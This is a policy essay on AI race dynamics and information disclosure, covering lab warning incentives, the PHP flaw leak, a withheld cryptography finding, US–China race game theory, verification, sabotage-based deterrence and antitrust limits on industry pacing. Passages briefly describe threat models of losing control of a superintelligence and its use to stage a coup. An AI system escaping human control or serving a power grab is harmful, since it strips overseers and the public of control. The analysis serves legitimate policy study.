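Ding modeled this dilemma. A laboratory that finds evidence of a danger can publish a warning, which helps defenders but also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. In a numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose when a rival speeds up, so 18% of those that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of other laboratories.

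Public warnings still make an accident slightly less likely in this example. Ding proves that they always do if a laboratory's only reward for warning is protection against the accident, because it would keep quiet if warning didn't lower the risk. The result no longer holds if a warning also brings publicity or a subsidy. If that extra reward is large enough, laboratories issue more warnings, the rival speeds up after each one, and the risk of an accident rises.

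Adding a confidential way to warn defenders works much better. With this option, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. The percentages come from invented inputs, and Ding assumes that confidential reports never leak. But the comparison is a good reason to give companies a private way to report dangers.

### The PHP leak

Security experts already have a rule, called *coordinated disclosure*, for information that could help attackers. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) explains that the details of a flaw stay private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves. The foundation supports PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

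The rule partly failed in October 2026. PHP's security team planned to announce two critical flaws and release the fixes together on 21 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a forum user revealed the flaws' existence and the range of affected versions a day early. European and British security agencies told organisations to get ready to install the fixes immediately. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks went offline.

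The leak seems to have done less harm than people feared. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first known attempts on 17 October, three days before the forum post, and that mass activity began only after the fixes came out. Somebody evidently knew about the flaws already. There were millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. Later attacks did compromise 24 firewalls, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

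Keeping knowledge of the bugs within a small group may also have done harm. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026, another team showed, with help from AI, that they were. Only a few maintainers had known about the problem during those two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). Publishing the bugs in 2024 might have helped an attacker find a way to exploit them first, but showing them to more trusted experts might have got them fixed sooner.

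### The cryptography announcement

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much more in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

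Withholding the methods is easier to justify here than for an ordinary software flaw. A website can install a fix in minutes, but replacing cryptography can take years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have hurried their own switch to the newer standards, don't plan to complete it until the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would give attackers a long head start. To protect themselves, users only need to know which standards are still safe, not how the methods work.

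Outsiders did get some independent confirmation. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, said the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). But governments are imperfect reviewers of this kind of secret because their intelligence agencies also break codes.

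The lack of detail left everyone else guessing. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...*, December 2026). Secrecy may not last long, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too, and it might not tell anyone.

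### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study AI risk at Cambridge, argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. People who think the winner will take everything have less patience for a slow, inclusive discussion of how to use AI well. They may also come to see foreign researchers as enemies. If each country then prepares for what it thinks the other is doing, the talk can produce a real race, with more corner-cutting and a higher risk of conflict. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

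Something like this happened in the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1961 the American government learned that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The false belief in a Soviet lead had helped to cause an arms race. Reliable information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented some of the build-up, so this is also an argument for independent checks.

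In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that claims of a US–China race to superintelligence have gone well beyond the evidence about China. *When the chips are down* (2026), written with three co-authors, examines people and companies in the technology industry as power brokers in the contest.

Rendall and colleagues give examples of Americans promoting the idea. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. He may sincerely fear China, but his company would also benefit from policies that help American AI developers. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

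Critics of the race can also reinforce the story of a race. A campaigner who warns that China is close to superintelligence, hoping to frighten people into caution, may instead persuade them to go faster. Yet avoiding the word "race" would not remove the pressure that OpenAI's chief scientist described when he explained why his company pursues self-improving AI. Critics can reduce the danger by saying exactly who is competing and for what. There is good evidence that American companies feel pressure from one another, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government is rushing to build superintelligence.

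### Which kinds of openness help?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of Armstrong's co-authors, thought that openness about safety methods and goals would probably be beneficial. He expected openness about source code, scientific discoveries and perhaps capabilities to spread AI's benefits in the short term, but thought it could also narrow the gap between competitors just before somebody built very advanced AI. A company with a year's lead can spend six months making its system safer without being overtaken, but not if openness has cut its lead to two months.

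Much of what the public needs to know falls into Bostrom's safer categories. A company can explain its safety rules, say when it has broken them, and describe the harm from an accident without teaching a rival how to build a better model. Disclosure is harder to judge for unreleased capabilities and technical weaknesses, because information about them matters to the public but also helps competitors or attackers.

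Releasing information in stages can help reduce these risks. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use its language model GPT-2 to produce deceptive text, so it released four versions between February and November, each larger than the last. By the end, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That may mean the caution worked, or that the model was never very dangerous. Two graduate students had built a similar model by August, which shows how quickly imitation can make a delay pointless.

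Delaying disclosure is useful only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of those its AI had found, and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). If every flaw had to stay secret until someone fixed it, thousands would stay secret for a long time. A publication deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but it may expose users if the maintainers are too overworked to meet it.

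Trusted reviewers can examine evidence that would be dangerous to publish, but each additional reviewer is another possible source of a leak. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with ten reviewers and 64% with 50. A single reviewer is less likely to leak a secret than a group, but more likely to miss something. A small group from several organisations is a sensible compromise for the most dangerous details, while far more people can check a company's safety rules.

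Secrecy also makes public debate worse. People can't judge a risk that nobody tells them about, and a company can call information hazardous when it is merely embarrassing. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic couldn't tell for themselves which of the removed passages would have helped competitors. Someone outside the company should therefore review each decision to withhold information, and the decision should expire unless the company can justify it again.

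The table applies these arguments to the main kinds of information. "Withhold" means that even reviewers should see the material only if they can't do their work without it.

| Subject | Publish | Share only with trusted reviewers | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety rules** | The rules, any changes to them and the reasons | Internal records that show whether the company followed them | Personal information about staff |
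| **Accidents** | What happened, who was harmed and what the company changed | Detailed logs and the technical cause | Anything that would let someone repeat the accident deliberately |
| **Unreleased models** | Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and what safeguards apply | Test results, rate of progress and plans for internal use | The model itself and the methods that make it more capable |
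| **Security flaws** | A warning and protective steps at once; technical details after most users are protected | Evidence that lets experts confirm and fix the flaw | Working attack tools |
| **Help with biological weapons** | The level of risk and the general type of safeguard | Test methods and results | Instructions that could help someone build a weapon |

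## Is scrutiny pointless if rivals will not slow down?

Suppose the American public examined the race, decided it was too dangerous and persuaded Congress to slow it down. If China carried on, Americans might give up their lead without making anybody safer. Some people therefore think that restraining American companies is futile, or even harmful, unless Chinese developers face the same limits.

### The case for getting there first

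Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China about AI, made this objection on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. His reason, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), was that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI.

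Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the argument in his June 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage, and feared that a dictatorship could use it to rule permanently. He concluded that democracies had to build it first. He also thought this would be safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could use part of its lead to work on alignment, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

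The argument can persuade even a government that fully accepts the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) rejects its conclusion but shows its appeal with an example. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If they think all these outcomes are equally bad, they will go ahead. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse their decision.

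The objection that rivals will not slow down is mainly an argument against giving outsiders the power to make decisions about AI development. A company that reports an accident or opens its records to evaluators loses little time, whatever China does.

### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Bessent's claim assumes that China wants what the leading American companies want. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the United States is betting hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power in pursuit of AGI, while China has a plan, with incentives and penalties, to spread AI quickly through its industries. Rendall and colleagues add that China has not adopted the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

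The Chinese leadership also has selfish reasons to fear losing control of AI, since a system that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule. President Xi Jinping said in a 2026 speech that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Some evidence points the other way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. Chinese companies could race without a government plan, as American companies do. Public statements are also a poor guide to secret programmes, because a government hiding one would make the same reassuring speeches. The evidence gives little reason to think Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence, but it can't rule that out.

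It is also not clear that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did too. In early October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Washington wanted a way for the two countries to warn each other of AI emergencies. By 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks include no commitment to slow AI development.

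China's state broadcaster published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for the talks. The first was that the two sides should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was that the United States should prove that any rules also bind its own companies, by investigating them and subjecting them to outside audits. The conditions may be a delaying tactic, but if China means them, scrutiny of American companies would make an agreement more likely.

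### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's site, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

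This compares only two sites. Chinese companies have other data centres, and some of their capacity may be hidden. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026).

The gap between the models is also much smaller than the gap between the data centres. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. The White House says that Chinese developers keep up partly by training on the answers of American models. If so, slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, because its developers would have less to copy. Computing power will matter more if AI takes over AI research.

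Bessent himself has said that China is "trailing substantially", in a clip played on a Brookings podcast. A country that is well ahead can delay briefly and keep its lead, though it can't delay indefinitely. The US government has already imposed short delays. It used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These measures did not apply to Chinese open models, so the government doesn't seem to believe that every delay means losing to China.

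### Two games with different endings

Whether two countries can both hold back depends on how they rank four outcomes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, shows how the ranking can change.

In their model, two countries each choose to develop AGI carefully or fast. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, *A*, and the other receives a smaller one, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both suffer harm, *c*, from accidents, misuse and war.

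Hurrying alone therefore improves a country's prospects by *(0.5 − x)(A − B)*, before subtracting *c*. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the gain is 24. The table shows what a country receives if the shared cost is below or above 24, alongside the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use.

| Outcome for one country | RAND's model, cost of 10 | RAND's model, cost of 40 | Katzke and Futerman |
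|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| It races alone | 74 | 44 | 2 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 26 | −4 | 0 |

When the cost is 10, each country does best by racing alone, second best if both hold back, third best if both race, and worst by holding back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-firm game earlier, and either country could gain 14 by breaking an agreement to hold back.

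When the cost is 40, a country that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too, getting 60 instead of 44, so it has no reason to cheat. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*. It is still a dilemma because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, getting 20 instead of −4. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable.

The payoffs also determine how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. In RAND's model, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than *(0.5 − x)(A − B)/c*. This threshold is 60% if the cost, *c*, is 40, and 24% if it is 100. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the threshold is 11%, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But if their value for mutual restraint were 3 instead of 10, a country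 would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman defend their ranking by arguing that the same power that makes a superintelligence seem worth racing for also makes the race dangerous. The argument for racing assumes that a superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power. If so, losing control of one would be a disaster for the country that built it, and a rival would have good reason to attack before the system was finished.

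This works only if leaders take those dangers seriously. An official who is sure they could control a superintelligence might value racing alone at more than 10, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. RAND's model also assumes that both countries rate the risks equally. If China put the danger at 40 and the United States put it at 10, the United States would race whatever China did, and China would race in response.

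Evidence about accidents can inform the public and change how countries behave. The Center for American Progress recommends giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks the United States can influence China if it is willing to "honestly show what we're observing".

An agreement may also be easier to reach while AGI still seems some way off. RAND's report extends the model to many rounds, in each of which AGI might arrive. Until it does, careful development may bring steadier rewards than racing. With a shared cost of 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each, mutual restraint is stable as long as it gives a country at least 0.74 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 14.

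### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be, compared with the value of winning, before a selfish country would pause. In their model, a country that races gains speed but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a country that pauses has no chance of causing one. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries. A cost of 2 means a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good.

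| Situation | Cost above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which each pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the outcome is twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first figure, both countries race. Between the two figures, they are in a trust dilemma. Above the second, both pause without needing an agreement. A pause becomes easier if the outcome of the race is harder to predict or the loser keeps more.

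Bessent could be right that China won't pause and still be wrong that the United States can't. In the model, a country that is well ahead can be better off pausing even while its rival races. In one such case, pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%. If a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good, the leader still pauses to avoid the risk of causing one, while the weaker country keeps racing.

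However, a "pause" in this model is closer to very careful development than to a halt, because it removes all danger from the country's own AI and the country can still win. A real pause would achieve less. Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control, but most of their evidence is open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. President Trump's talk of a "hoax" in September 2026 is evidence against that claim. The assumptions deserve a close look because two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

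### Three ways a race could go wrong

Rendall and colleagues compare three dangers of racing. The simplest is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can come first. If the United States provoked a race, China might devote far more resources to it.

A race could also start a war. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missiles and aircraft, so each side might overestimate its chances. A nuclear power might be quicker to attack in a crisis if it feared that a rival's AI could find its submarines or block its missiles. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

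Rendall and colleagues don't think a preventive attack is certain. National leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country. But they might take the risk if they could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Katzke and Futerman point out that secrecy doesn't solve this. If spies can steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, the leading country loses its advantage. If they can't, its rival has more reason to attack.

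The third danger is losing control of the AI, which would hurt the winner as much as the loser. Aschenbrenner hoped that a lead would provide time to prevent this. His plan could work only if China neither attacked nor caught up, and if the American government used the time for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Victory could also endanger democracy at home, because the few people controlling a superintelligence able to defeat any foreign army could also use it to stage a coup.

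All this counts strongly against a race. But Bessent could accept every point and reply that the United States would still face these dangers if it held back and China did not. The best answer to him would be an agreement that both sides could rely on.

### Cheating, inspection and sabotage

RAND's report mentions the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of rivals restraining themselves, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspection system that might have exposed this cheating.

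AI projects are harder to hide in one respect, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres that are visible in satellite images. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. To find out, countries would need inspectors, whistleblowers or devices on the chips that record how they are used.

An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal military secrets, a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think this would be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary commercial AI. That distinction is less clear than they suggest, because the models that American companies sell to the public are closely related to those the companies use to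 automate their own research.

Rendall and colleagues warn that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Inspections of large data centres might therefore work for some years, but not for ever. Even a temporary agreement could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

Some strategists would rely on deterrence instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each power should be ready to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking its data centres. The great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require anyone's consent. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Deterrence also depends on knowing what the other side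 is building, and a country that knew enough to time an attack could probably also check whether its rival was keeping an agreement.

Some steps are useful even if China doesn't reciprocate. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues would treat methods for aligning AI the same way. The Center for American Progress thinks it could be worth publishing American research on alignment and control even if China published nothing in return. This might help Chinese developers build better products, but it would also make a Chinese accident less likely.

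### Could companies agree to slow down?

American companies also say they can't slow down alone, though their nearest rivals are other American companies. Amodei addressed both problems in September 2026 with his three-step plan for pacing. The first step was to admit embedded evaluators. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach whatever agreement they could verify with authoritarian ones. The steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

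Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain this time without losing America's lead. The second step would therefore work without China only while that lead lasted. But *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

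American antitrust law makes the second step difficult. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, because customers usually suffer when rivals agree to hold back better products. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would endanger public safety.

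A company may still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, and companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. The legal risk begins when they make promises to one another. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one.

On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), reported their claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will need to show more than several executives expressing the same opinion in the same week. But the suit could make company lawyers nervous about any joint discussion of the speed of AI development.

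An exemption could also help the leading companies protect themselves from competition. They could set safety standards that only they could afford, or use safety talks to discuss prices and release dates. A 90-day waiting period is a nuisance to a company that has just raised $100 billion, but it would use up half the money of a start-up with enough to last six months. On the other hand, companies that agreed to slow down would give competitors outside the agreement a chance to catch up, which a cartel would not normally want.

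The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question it posed opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to specify which subjects companies may discuss, and could require them to publish whatever they agree. A law that set the pace directly would be better still, because elected representatives, not the companies, would choose the limits.

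### Four proposals for slowing or governing AI

The most ambitious of four recent proposals is *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It describes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead use American law to ban superintelligence.

The other two initiatives would require less. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that six countries and ten companies had signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI's risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

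| Proposal | What it would require | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay to 2040** | No superintelligence for about 14 years | At least the United States and China, and eventually any country able to build it |
| **Sanders–Casar bill** | A ban on superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, a pause in advanced development, and a new federal department | Congress and the president |
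| **Paris Call** | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits | Only those who choose to sign, which so far excludes the United States, China, Google and Meta |
| **UN call** | A global framework with independent oversight, within a year | The world's governments |

Bessent's objection is strongest against the Sanders–Casar bill, because it would bind only American developers. It hardly applies to the Paris Call, because nothing in it would make a signatory give up its lead. The delay to 2040 would fully resolve the objection if China joined and inspections worked, but those are the hardest conditions to meet. In general, the proposals that would slow the race most also need the most agreement.

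An agreement to delay powerful AI until 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036, and any new president could abandon it. It would need support from voters in both parties who understood why they were waiting and what they were giving up, and public debate could help build that understanding. American negotiators would also have to convince China, which has no such elections, that their promise would outlast the administration that made it.

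The most useful debate about the Sanders–Casar bill would be about its details, starting with how many existing systems it would cover. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Hearings could establish whether lawmakers can define self-improvement clearly, given that AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. They could also establish what the United States would do if China did not adopt the same rule.

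The Paris Call has no penalties, so without the threat of embarrassment, a company could sign it and change nothing. Journalists and researchers could create that threat by asking each company which models outsiders had tested, and why it had decided that testing others was not "appropriate".

The UN's process would give a say to countries that have no frontier AI companies. These countries can't force the United States or China to slow down, but they buy AI products, host data centres and supply materials for chips, so they have some bargaining power. A year is very little time for nearly 200 countries to negotiate, but AI could change a great deal before the deadline.
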